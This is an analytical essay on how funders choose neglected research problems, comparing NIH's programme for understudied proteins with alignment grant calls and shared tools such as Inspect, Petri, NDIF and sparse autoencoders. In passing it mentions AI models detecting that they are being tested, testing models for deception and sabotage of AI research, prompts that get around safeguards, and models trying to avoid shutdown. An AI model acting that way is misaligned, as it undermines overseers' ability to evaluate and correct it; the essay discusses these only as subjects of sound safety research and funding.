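It also warned that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". There is a good reason for this bias, because evaluators who don't understand a field will struggle to tell good proposals from bad. But funders who support only what they know how to assess are also subject to the streetlight effect.

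Open Philanthropy published no measure of neglect, but it did apply the idea within interpretability. It wanted new ways to find what a model's internal activity represents, and said it hoped to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders because they were the most widely studied approach. This is a useful precedent because interpretability as a whole may be fairly crowded even though particular approaches to it are not, and it is easier to see what researchers are working on within an area than to compare whole areas.

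MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement for trainee grantmakers and shows some of the current process. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced people in AI safety. Its trainees at Coefficient Giving may write assessments of a possible project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, or draft a section of a future call. Drafting a section usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outsiders. The review can't reveal problems that nobody has written about, so finding those depends largely on whom the trainee talks to.

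The UK AI Security Institute came closest to giving neglect as its reason for choosing topics. In the introduction to its research areas, The Alignment Project says it deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". This is the institute's opinion, and it gives no figures for how much attention each area gets.

The areas also vary in detail. The longest lists of open questions tend to be on subjects that the institute's own teams and collaborators have worked on. Many are about scalable oversight (supervising an AI on tasks that people can't easily check) and debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The Alignment Project tells readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance, but applicants may still favour those subjects because it is easier to write a proposal when somebody has already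 broken the problem down.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to the disciplines they know. The institute wanted people who had never considered alignment. An economist, for example, may never have heard of scalable oversight but will recognise a question about incentives. NIH didn't need anything similar, because the scientists it wanted already worked on proteins.

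Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds scientific research, sets out three aims in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026): to understand and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to oversee AI systems that outperform people or interact with one another. Each aim covers so many questions that most alignment researchers could find one that fits their work.

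Schmidt Sciences narrows the call by listing nine kinds of work it will not fund. These include product engineering, policy research, watermarking, filters on a model's inputs or outputs, and projects that are only about interpretability, for which it opened a separate call. Some work qualifies only if it has a scientific purpose. For example, a search for new ways to trick a model has to contribute to the general science of robustness.

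Schmidt Sciences has made a claim about neglect only for the field as a whole. Michael Belinsky, who led its AI safety programme, called the science of AI safety "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". Now that AI safety funding is growing so fast, such a general claim is of little help in choosing between areas.

All three alignment funders were willing to consider good proposals outside their lists, but NIH would not review such proposals. A biologist can tell at once whether a protein is on a list, whereas two alignment researchers could disagree about whether a project counts as work on scalable oversight, so decisions under a strict rule would often depend on wording. However, a flexible rule lets applicants make existing projects qualify with little change.

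### What alignment reviewers look for

The alignment funders differ more in how they judge applications than in what they ask for. Open Philanthropy set eligibility criteria for each area and had applicants first submit a 300-word expression of interest. Staff then asked promising applicants for more information and spoke to them by video call. The institute and Schmidt Sciences each published general criteria, which can be compared with NIH's.

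| | NIH, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Alignment Project, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the list? | NIH, by applying fixed conditions | Staff, with technical advisers | The UK AI Security Institute | Schmidt Sciences, with outside experts |
| Did they measure neglect? | Yes, from papers and funding | No, staff used judgement | No, the institute judged which areas the field underrates | No, it judged the whole field underfunded |
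| How narrow is the list? | About 310 named proteins and nothing else | 21 areas, with others possible | Two broad questions, with suggestions for each discipline | Three broad aims and nine exclusions |
| What do reviewers judge? | Significance, investigators, innovation, approach, environment | Criteria specific to each area | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, team and resources | Fit with the agenda, rigour, impact, feasibility, team, cost-effectiveness |
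| Must applicants argue for importance? | Yes, for the chosen protein | Staff might ask them to | The institute suggests it | Yes, including how the work reduces risk |

No funder in the table asks reviewers to score neglect. NIH did not need them to, because it had already measured neglect for every protein on its list. The alignment funders had not measured it, so neglect affects their decisions only to the extent that staff considered it when writing their lists.

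A criterion for innovation is a poor substitute for one that rewards work on neglected problems. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, says that proposals should be original and go beyond incremental improvements. A clever new method for a heavily studied problem would meet that standard, but a routine first study of an unstudied problem might not. Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH's grants for innovative research were as concentrated on popular genes as research in general. The institute's relevance criterion comes closer because proposals can meet it by filling gaps in existing knowledge, but they can also meet it in other ways.

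The funders also differ in how much they require applicants to justify a problem's importance. The UK AI Security Institute gave applicants 500 words to describe the problem and suggested that they "may wish" to explain why it was important. Schmidt Sciences wants a plausible argument that a successful project would meaningfully reduce the risks from frontier AI (the most capable systems). That is stricter than NIH's requirement, which a better understanding of the protein could be enough to meet. It needs to be stricter because NIH had already limited its list to protein families that contain drug targets, while a list of broad alignment questions has no comparable filter for importance.

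To judge actionability, the institute looks for tangible outputs, a route by which somebody will use them, and a fit with the needs of industry and regulators. This is reasonable for a government fund that has to account for its spending, but a new test for AI agents will usually meet the criterion more easily than a theorem about what agents are. A funder could count a theoretical result as actionable if it would let other researchers start work they can't do now. NIH judged its grants in a similar way, by whether they would lead to a larger project.

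Schmidt Sciences gives the most practical advice on why proposals fail. It says weak proposals lack a central focus, promise to "explore" something without naming any experiments, or do not state what would happen if the project succeeded and what everyone would learn if it failed. Stating what a failure would teach is especially useful for neglected problems, where failure is likely. If an applicant can say in advance which approach she will have ruled out after a year, a reviewer can see some value in her work even if the project fails.

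Funders keep judging projects after making the award. The institute normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. Schmidt Sciences funds long projects through a series of one-year gifts, with later years dependent on progress toward the goals in the proposal (*Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). These terms protect funders from paying for work that never happens, but they also favour projects with steady, visible results, the bias Wentworth complained about. A milestone such as "decide whether this approach can work" would be fairer to projects on hard problems than a promised number of papers.

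The institute welcomed people who were just starting to explore alignment, but its reviewers considered the team's track record and asked for up to five relevant past outputs. This made applying harder for newcomers. To help, the institute gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who advised them on improving the full proposal over four weeks. An independent panel then judged the proposals, so sponsors did not score ones they had helped to write. NIH offered no such support in its small-grant call. Sponsors are probably worth the staff time in a field that needs people from elsewhere.

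The UK AI Security Institute told applicants to the Alignment Project that each funder in the coalition might score applications by its own criteria, so the final decision could also depend on who was paying. This makes it easier to bring governments, philanthropies and companies into one fund, but applicants can't know exactly which criteria they have to meet.

### What the funders have supported since

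According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those, or about 59%.

Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, when reviewers had only a short expression of interest from each applicant. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. The institute set that timetable before it knew how many people would apply, and it says it assessed every submission against all five criteria. Even so, it is hard for reviewers to recognise the value of an unfamiliar idea from a short summary when they have many applications to assess.

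The institute's three examples of funded projects differ widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with as little capacity as possible to pursue its own goals. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to work out what rules should govern AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are developing a training method whose results are easier to predict. Economists and physicists would be unlikely to find such projects through a list of the usual alignment agendas, so the sorting by discipline may have helped, although these examples alone can't prove it.

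When it announced these awards, the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but it now expects to run other academic grant programmes instead. NIH ran five rounds of its small grants, which gave rejected applicants several chances to reapply and NIH several chances to correct its list. A researcher from another field who spends months learning about alignment for one call and is rejected may well return to their previous work if there is no second call.

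The results of Open Philanthropy's call are harder to trace because Coefficient Giving makes technical grants in several ways. MATS puts the technical AI safety team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025, so the $40 million planned for the call would be roughly a quarter of the total. The team also approaches potential grantees directly to interest them in important neglected work. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports a grant of $412,500 over two years for making AI agents safer and more reliable, but it is unclear whether the grant came through the call.

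That grant alone is more than four times the limit for an NIH pilot project. The planned budget for Open Philanthropy's call was about four times the direct cost of all 98 NIH grants. Alignment funders evidently have enough money for a large programme of small exploratory grants. Open Philanthropy was willing to make grants as small as $50,000 and offered quick funding for expenses such as access to AI models. But it reserved none of the money for first attempts at neglected problems.

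Schmidt Sciences made smaller awards in its 2025 round, including $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan to study when language models reason toward a conclusion they already favour (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026). For 2026 it offered up to $1 million in a lower tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in an upper tier, with applications due in May. It was most interested in ambitious proposals for the upper tier, where it gave priority to projects that would be the lead researcher's main focus. That priority suits a funder who wants researchers to change what they work on, since a professor can easily accept a small grant without changing much about how they spend the week.

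### Would an AI company do the work anyway?

A funder of alignment research has to consider whether AI companies may be about to do the proposed work themselves, an issue that hardly comes up in the NIH call. These companies employ many alignment researchers and need their products to behave well. The work may also make AI systems more capable, and a funder worried about powerful AI might not want to speed that up.

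NIH did apply a version of the first test, but it checked only for overlap with teams it was already funding through the programme. It rejected proposals for work identical to what the IDG Consortium was already doing, and gave low priority to similar ones. The Consortium published its current projects so that applicants could check, and NIH staff decided what counted as overlap without input from Consortium members. The call had no such rule about work by drug companies, which was probably safe because companies have little reason to study a protein before anyone knows whether it matters to a disease.

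For alignment, the two concerns can go into one rough formula. Let B be the safety benefit of a project and H the harm it does by making AI more capable sooner. Let p be the probability that a company would soon do the same work anyway. The expected value that a grant adds is then

(1 − p) × (B − H).

If a company would certainly do the work anyway, p is 1 and the grant adds neither benefit nor harm, apart from the wasted money. Any harm from advancing capabilities counts most when no company would otherwise do the work. A funder who worries about capabilities should therefore scrutinise most closely the proposals that nobody else is pursuing, which also score well on neglect.

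Suppose an interpretability project has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, and there is an 80% probability that a company would do it without the grant. The grant then adds 20% of the net benefit of 8, or 1.6. A theoretical project with a benefit of 4, no harm and a 10% probability of being done anyway adds 3.6. The funder should prefer the theoretical project, even though the interpretability project is more useful in itself. The two grants would add the same amount if the probability for the interpretability project were 55%, so the funder only needs a fair idea of whether it is above or below that figure.

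The formula treats a company's version as equal in usefulness to the funded one. Often it would be less useful, because the company might keep the results to itself or finish two years later. In either case, the formula undervalues the grant.

None of the alignment funders lists this as a general criterion. Schmidt Sciences' exclusions of product engineering and model filters would have a similar effect, since companies already have plenty of reasons to pay for both. Schmidt Sciences does not explain these exclusions. It also bars for-profit companies from leading a project, though they may join as partners. This prevents it from paying a company directly for work the company would have done anyway, but a university can just as easily duplicate a company's work.

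The institute's criteria could even favour such duplication, because they reward proposals that fit the needs of industry, and industry would often pay for the work it needs most. However, the coalition includes AI companies, which could tell the institute in confidence which shortlisted proposals overlap with their internal projects. The institute's staff would have to make the final judgement, as NIH's did, because a company might prefer that public money pay for research it wants.

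Researchers were raising the capability question before these calls. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure the problem for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They combined many models' results on general tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. More capable models reliably did better on several well-known safety benchmarks, so researchers who report progress on one of these may have shown only that newer models are more capable.

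This is a good reason to distrust a benchmark as evidence of progress in safety, but a weaker reason to reject a project. A safety problem that shrinks as models improve may still be serious in the models people use now. The correlation also can't show whether safety improved because models became more capable or because the companies with the best models also did the most safety work. Either could explain Barak's observation that more capable models have been better aligned by several measures.

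More recent criteria from Schmidt Sciences require a fuller argument. A proposal for a new benchmark is considered uncompetitive unless it explains why the results would be valid. Applicants could show that the benchmark measures the property it is supposed to measure, predicts how a model behaves in real use, or remains informative once developers start training models to do well on it. Schmidt Sciences also excludes general capability tests with no clear link to safety. A benchmark that only tracked capability would have trouble meeting these standards, and the funder could recognise this without computing a correlation.

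A company's own evaluations may also be no substitute for outside ones, because even when the testing is thorough, outsiders have reason to doubt a favourable result. Companies seem to accept this to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to pay for the AI Safety Fund, which is partly meant to support independent and standardised evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A philanthropy that rejected outside evaluation projects because companies already run their own would be applying the test too crudely.

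Funders have to judge interpretability project by project. Anthropic has the largest group in McAleese's count, so a general proposal to improve the standard methods is likely to duplicate company work. Schmidt Sciences' separate interpretability call is narrower. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) summarises the call's three directions as detecting deceptive behaviour, steering models to be more truthful, and applying both sets of methods, with $300,000 to $1 million per project. Any company that sells a chatbot wants it to be truthful, so companies seem most likely to pay for the steering work. They also need to detect deception, but regulators and customers would benefit from methods that don't require trusting the company.

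Benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods, which are on Open Philanthropy's list, are a better candidate for outside funding. Every group would benefit from them, but no single company would benefit enough to have a strong reason to build them for everyone.

Theory usually does well on the test, since companies have less reason to pay for results that may take years to become useful, but it isn't automatically safe. Silverstein and Ganguli want to make the outcome of training more predictable, so that developers can steer it toward safer models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they will also study whether changing a standard component of language models can speed up training and improve performance. A company would value both, but a funder worried about capabilities would count them as drawbacks. The institute may well have been right to fund the project, since predictable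 training could be very useful for alignment. But reviewers using only its five published criteria would have had nowhere to record those drawbacks.

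## Paying for shared tools and open materials

A call for proposals can persuade researchers to take on a neglected problem, but they also need something to study it with. NIH built its programme on the idea that scientists start to study a neglected protein once somebody has either made a tool for studying it or found biochemical, cellular or animal evidence that it matters to health.

Müller, Ackloo and colleagues (2021) go further in *Target 2035* and call the lack of tools the main obstacle. This view is to be expected, because they belong to an alliance of academic and industrial scientists that wants to provide a research tool for nearly every human protein by 2035. But it is also consistent with Stoeger and colleagues' finding that ease of study helps to predict a gene's number of papers.

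A single laboratory rarely has enough reason to make a tool for everybody. Suppose a compound costs $500,000 to develop and would be worth $50,000 to each of 20 laboratories. Together they would gain $1 million, twice the cost, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone. A laboratory that did make the compound might keep it to itself, because rivals could use it to publish first. A funder can solve both problems by paying for the compound and requiring its developer to make it available to everyone.

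### How biologists make a shared tool

The first step is to produce tools centrally. NIH's centres worked on whole families of proteins, because a method that works on one kinase often works on related ones. The NIH Common Fund lists methods for finding and making small molecules that act on G-protein-coupled receptors, a tool that measures the amounts of different kinases in cell lines and biopsies, and mouse models for studying ion channels.

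A chemical probe is a small molecule that scientists use to change what a protein does in a living cell and so learn what the protein is for. By Müller and colleagues' standard, a probe must be potent, work inside cells, and bind to one protein or at most two or three very similar ones. Ideally it also comes with a negative control, usually a near-identical compound that leaves the target alone. If cells respond in the same way to both compounds, the target is probably not the cause of the response.

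These checks matter more for a shared tool than for a private one. Suppose a compound sold as a blocker of an understudied kinase also blocks a well-studied kinase that cells need in order to divide. The cells stop dividing, and the researchers conclude that the understudied kinase controls growth. Ten laboratories using the same compound will all get this result and seem to confirm one another. If each had made its own compound, some would probably have found something different.

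The third step is to distribute the tools. An open reagent is a research material that any laboratory may obtain and use without restriction. EUbOPEN, a European partnership of universities and companies, set out to make the largest freely available collection of research compounds. It planned a library of 4,000 to 5,000 compounds that would cover a third of the druggable genome, with measurements of each compound's potency, selectivity and activity in cells. Chemical suppliers would keep the compounds available after the project ended.

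NIH's small grants came last and also served as a test of the programme's materials. Reviewers gave applicants credit for using those materials. NIH expected recipients to share their data, protocols and any new tools through the programme's outreach centre, so each user could improve the materials available to the next.

### What plays these parts in alignment

Alignment researchers have most of the same parts, though different organisations provide them and nobody coordinates the whole chain.

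| Part | Biology | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Something to study | Cells and mice | Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training |
| Tools | Chemical probes and antibodies | Software libraries, ready-made interpretability components, evaluation frameworks |
| Distribution | Chemical suppliers and repositories | Downloads, hosted models, credits for computing or for access to commercial models |
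| Quality checks | Negative controls and measurements of selectivity | Benchmarks and comparisons with simpler methods |
| Small grants that test the tools | NIH pilot projects | No regular equivalent |

Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit EleutherAI, is a well-known source of the checkpoints researchers need to see how a behaviour develops during training. Libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight let researchers read or change the activity inside a model without rewriting its code.

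The largest release of interpretability components came from a company, Google DeepMind. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes free tools for every size of Gemma 3, the company's family of open-weight models. Most are sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activity into interpretable features, or transcoders, which do something similar for a model's computations. To make them, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. It has not said how much this cost, but few universities could have done it.

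The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that hosts very large models for researchers. As Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF*, a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer. The NNsight software turns it into a description of which model activity to record or change. NDIF then runs the experiment on a model it has already loaded, and many researchers can share one copy.

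A model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. Storing it would fill more than ten of the 80-gigabyte chips that well-equipped laboratories use. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists a model of this size among those the project offers, and reports a reach of more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. These are the project's own totals, and they don't show how many people run experiments regularly or how many study alignment.

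The main shared tool for evaluations is Inspect, a framework for testing AI models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. Two years later, it had more than 240 contributors and a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, abandoned its internal framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo's switch is better evidence of Inspect's value than a download count, because Apollo already had an alternative.

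Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates part of an alignment audit. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI model, the auditor, acts it out in conversation with the model under test, and another model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri* reports a first trial on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every new Claude model, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would see its results as neutral.

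Google DeepMind and Anthropic were each willing to pay for the first version of a tool. Anthropic also needed Petri for its own models, so philanthropic funding would probably have added little. Outside funding may help more later, when a tool needs maintenance or an independent organisation to run it.

Computing is the subsidy least tied to a particular research problem. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing, data and models, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. Its highlighted projects include NDIF, but also work on crop pests, cervical cancer and knots. Such a programme helps researchers do what they already wanted to do. To move them toward a neglected problem, a funder has to provide the computing specifically for work on that problem, as Open Philanthropy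 did when it offered to pay for computing and model access within its 21 research areas.

### How software differs from a reagent

A laboratory that runs out of a compound has to get more from somebody who can make it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so serving a thousand users need not cost much more than serving ten. Hosted models are an exception, because every experiment uses time on expensive chips.

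However, a sparse autoencoder works only with the model whose activity it was trained on, whereas a good chemical probe can stay useful for decades because the human protein doesn't change. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, was made for Gemma 2, so Google DeepMind had to train a new set of autoencoders for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that a widely used training course would have to change its materials too. Researchers may also stay with an older model because its tools are familiar. Several of the sparse autoencoder studies below, including two from 2026, used Gemma 2.

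Evaluations age in less obvious ways. *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that maintains Inspect's collection of tests, describes the problems in unusual detail. When a test relies on other people's software, an update can break it or change its results without anyone noticing. Some tests came from research code that nobody was maintaining. Users told Arcadia Impact that they didn't fully trust the tests and repeated the quality checks themselves, so sharing the tests saved much less effort than it should have. Petri has the further problem that models can often detect that they are being tested. Its third version came with an add-on that copies the instructions and software of a model's real deployment.

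Upkeep is hard to fund even when everyone agrees it is useful. For September to November 2025, Arcadia Impact asked AISI for enough money to raise its staff from 1.5 to 3 full-time equivalents. It got enough for 1.2, so it sought another $50,000 through Manifund. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a budget he distributes there but thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over. Apollo relies on Inspect, so Hobbhahn had an interest in the outcome, but he was probably right, because an organisation that has to raise money every few months can't easily promise to keep a tool working for years.

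Access is a harder problem than upkeep, because the most capable models are usually closed. Companies let outsiders send questions to these models, but not inspect or change their internal activity. Even when researchers use open models, they often choose weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, although much better open models existed. They suggest this is partly because of the engineering needed to run a large model. A subsidy can reduce this streetlight effect, and NDIF was designed to do so.

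Subsidising open models does not let researchers see what happens inside closed ones. However, NNsight keeps the experiment separate from the model, so a company could in principle run outsiders' experiments on its own computers without handing over the model. The company would still have to limit what the results revealed, and it would need a reason to take part. A funder could offer to pay for the computing and for staff to check the requests.

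The last difference is that a shared tool can also help people make AI more capable. Arcadia Impact says that some users of its tests are developing the software around an AI agent and want to measure how much more the agent can do. Safety researchers need such measurements to find out what a model can do, but a company can use them to improve a product. A funder at least knows who will do the work under a project grant, but for an open tool it has to judge the likely effect of everyone who might use it.

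### When a shared tool is worth its cost

A simple rule can tell a funder whether a tool is worth paying for. Let n be the number of research groups that would otherwise build the tool themselves, and let c be what each would spend. Without a shared tool, they spend n × c in total. If the funder builds it once for a cost of C and everyone uses it, the total is C. The subsidy therefore saves money when

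C < n × c.

For software, C has to include upkeep. Users also spend something on learning the shared tool and checking that it works, which reduces what each of them saves. With F for the cost of building the tool, u for yearly upkeep, T for the number of years and a for each user's costs of adopting it, the rule becomes

F + uT < n × (c − a).

Here c covers building and maintaining a private version for the same T years.

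Arcadia Impact's figures allow a rough calculation. It needed £90,000 to pay about three full-time equivalents for three months, which is £10,000 per person per month, or £360,000 a year for the team. If each group would otherwise spend three person-months a year, or £30,000, getting the same tests to work, the upkeep would cover its cost with 12 groups. If each group still spends a month repeating the quality checks, it saves only £20,000, and 18 groups are needed. Better checking by the maintainers could therefore be worth as much as several new users.

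It is harder to judge whether NDIF saves more than it costs. If its $9 million grant is divided among 100 institutions, each would have to save $90,000 to cover it. The chips for a model with 405 billion parameters cost far more than that, but most institutions would have rented them briefly or done without. If only 20 would have hosted large models themselves, each of those would have to save $450,000. The grant also isn't the whole cost, because NDIF runs on a computing cluster at the University of Illinois.

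A cheap tool needs much less use to justify its cost. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which has about 400 members. The coalition had already created a common format for evaluation results, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had adopted. The grant pays for a public dashboard that uses the results. If the benefit were spread evenly over the members, each would have to gain only about $160, or the value of a few hours of work, to cover the grant.

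The rule has a large gap when it comes to neglected problems, because often nobody would have built the tool alone. In that case n is zero, and the rule would reject every tool, including most of what NIH made for obscure proteins. The benefit comes instead from people who start new work because the tool exists. If m people do so, and v is the value of each person's new work beyond what they would otherwise have done, the full rule is

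C < n × c + m × v.

Suppose a $300,000 tool would save nobody any money but would lead ten researchers to start work on a neglected problem. It is worth buying if each researcher's new work is worth at least $30,000 more than the work they would have done instead. A funder can estimate how much money a tool would save by asking research groups about their budgets. To estimate the added value of the new work, the funder has to decide whether the problem matters, and that value can be negative if the tool draws people away from something better.

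### How sparse autoencoders drew a crowd

Interpretability researchers have had to face that possibility with sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, and most of the numbers respond to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to reconstruct the original from it. If x is the original list, z the longer list and x̂ the reconstruction, training looks for the lowest value of

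‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a measure of how active z is).

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises having many active entries, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In one typical example, 2,304 numbers become 73,728 features, and at most a few hundred are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one idea. Anthropic made the method famous in 2024 by strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which caused a chatbot to mention the bridge in every answer.

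Two papers in 2023 had already attracted a lot of interest in sparse autoencoders before shared tools made it much easier for others to join in. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) compares another method with sparse autoencoders, and uses only public ones because training them is so expensive. A researcher without a large computing budget could study the layers and models that somebody else had trained sparse autoencoders for, or train a small set and hope that the results carried over. By early 2025, enough researchers were working on sparse autoencoders that Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives.

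Sparse autoencoders also came with a convenient measure of progress, the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Anyone could try to lower it, and many researchers did. But according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lower error may not make sparse autoencoders much better at the tasks people care about.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this directly. They collected 113 tasks in which a probe, a simple classifier, has to read a fact from a model's internal activity, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they compared several methods and kept whichever did best on trial data, as a practitioner might. With plenty of data, sparse autoencoders were chosen for 14 tasks when added to the options, and average performance fell slightly. Adding them gave no meaningful advantage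 when data were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression also did better than sparse autoencoder probes when some of the training labels were wrong or the test questions differed from the training ones.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to safety. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that used new tricks to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

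The same team had released Gemma Scope, so it had good reason to want a better result. It gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt about the quality checks in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally look like success. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best found 43%.

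They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping important parts at or close to their random starting values. If the standard tests measured what an autoencoder had learned, these restricted versions would have done much worse than normal ones. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to a model. One restricted version could still turn each feature up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, so it wasn't entirely random. Even so, a test that gives both kinds nearly the same score can't show that a released set is good.

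These restricted autoencoders serve as a negative control does in biology, but they came well after hundreds of researchers had started using the tool. Before paying for a large release, a funder could require a comparison like this and another against the best simple method. Both cost little compared with training autoencoders for every layer of a model.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have two main answers to the negative results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of these results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. A researcher who wants to detect or encourage a known concept can write a prompt or train a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Researchers have used them to find themes that predict how many people will click on a headline, and to study what a model represents while it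 adds two numbers.

This is a good answer because an auditor can't name a hidden goal in advance. It is also easier to defend when somebody can check the discovery separately. For example, a theme that predicts clicks on new headlines is useful even if the model has no matching feature, but a claim about a model's hidden goal is harder to check, so it matters more whether the feature is real. Simple methods are competitive here too. Sparse autoencoders helped both Kantamneni's team and Smith's find misleading patterns in their data, but Kantamneni's team got similar results without them.

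Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue instead that earlier tests used sparse autoencoders badly. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, had found them worse than simple methods at steering a model's answers toward a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the autoencoders' features using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a suitable strength for each feature. The features then steered nearly as well as a standard form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as asking the model in a prompt. But they tested only the features that best matched a tag, whereas someone with a particular concept in mind needs a feature for that concept. Their method also needs labelled data, and sparse autoencoders were originally attractive partly because they didn't need any.

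The comparisons did change what some people worked on. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on an agenda that applies lighter tools, such as probes, to specific safety problems. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2, hoping others would find it useful, and improved the training method to address some known flaws. Releasing it is reasonable if people use it to look for unknown concepts and check what they find. The saving in the break-even rule would be large either way, because it is expensive for a group to train these tools on its own, but a large saving makes the subsidy efficient only if people should be using the tools.

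### Which neglected problems need a tool

Subsidising a tool makes most sense when researchers already know what they would do with it. Access to the internal workings of large models is a good example, since researchers could run many of the same experiments on large models as on small ones. Interpretability benchmarks are another, and the history of sparse autoencoders suggests that the field needed such benchmarks sooner.

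AI security, a neighbouring field, seems to be in a similar position. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* sets out an agenda that the security company Irregular wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, drawing on advice from more than 20 experts. It rates shared resources, assessment methods and ways to respond to incidents as the most cost-effective priorities, and says the field lacks common tools of this kind. The most important priorities mostly need large institutions or deep technical research, so a funder that paid only for the cheap tools would leave much of the most important work undone.

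Other neglected problems lack a clear question. This is mostly true of two of the three areas for which Open Philanthropy set a high bar: conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The same goes for the problem of how humans could check a plan too complex for them to understand, for which the *Shallow review* counted no agendas. More computing would let people run more experiments, but somebody first has to work out which experiments would be informative. Until then, a funder would do better to pay for researchers' time than for computing.

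Corrigibility, the problem of AI systems that have reasons to resist correction, has an empirical part and a theoretical part. Researchers can test whether today's models try to avoid being shut down, and a tool like Petri makes this easier. It is much less clear how to describe a system far more capable than its developers that would still let them correct it. If a funder pays only for the testing tool, researchers will probably do more testing, and the number of corrigibility papers could rise without much progress on the theory. AI systems may be able to help with the theory too, as Resolution hopes, but they will need a precise statement of what to prove.

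A funder can find out whether researchers need a shared tool by asking several research groups what they would do with it in the first month and what they would conclude from each possible result. If the groups describe similar experiments and lack the same tool, it is probably worth building once for all of them. If they can't say what a result would mean, they don't yet need a tool.

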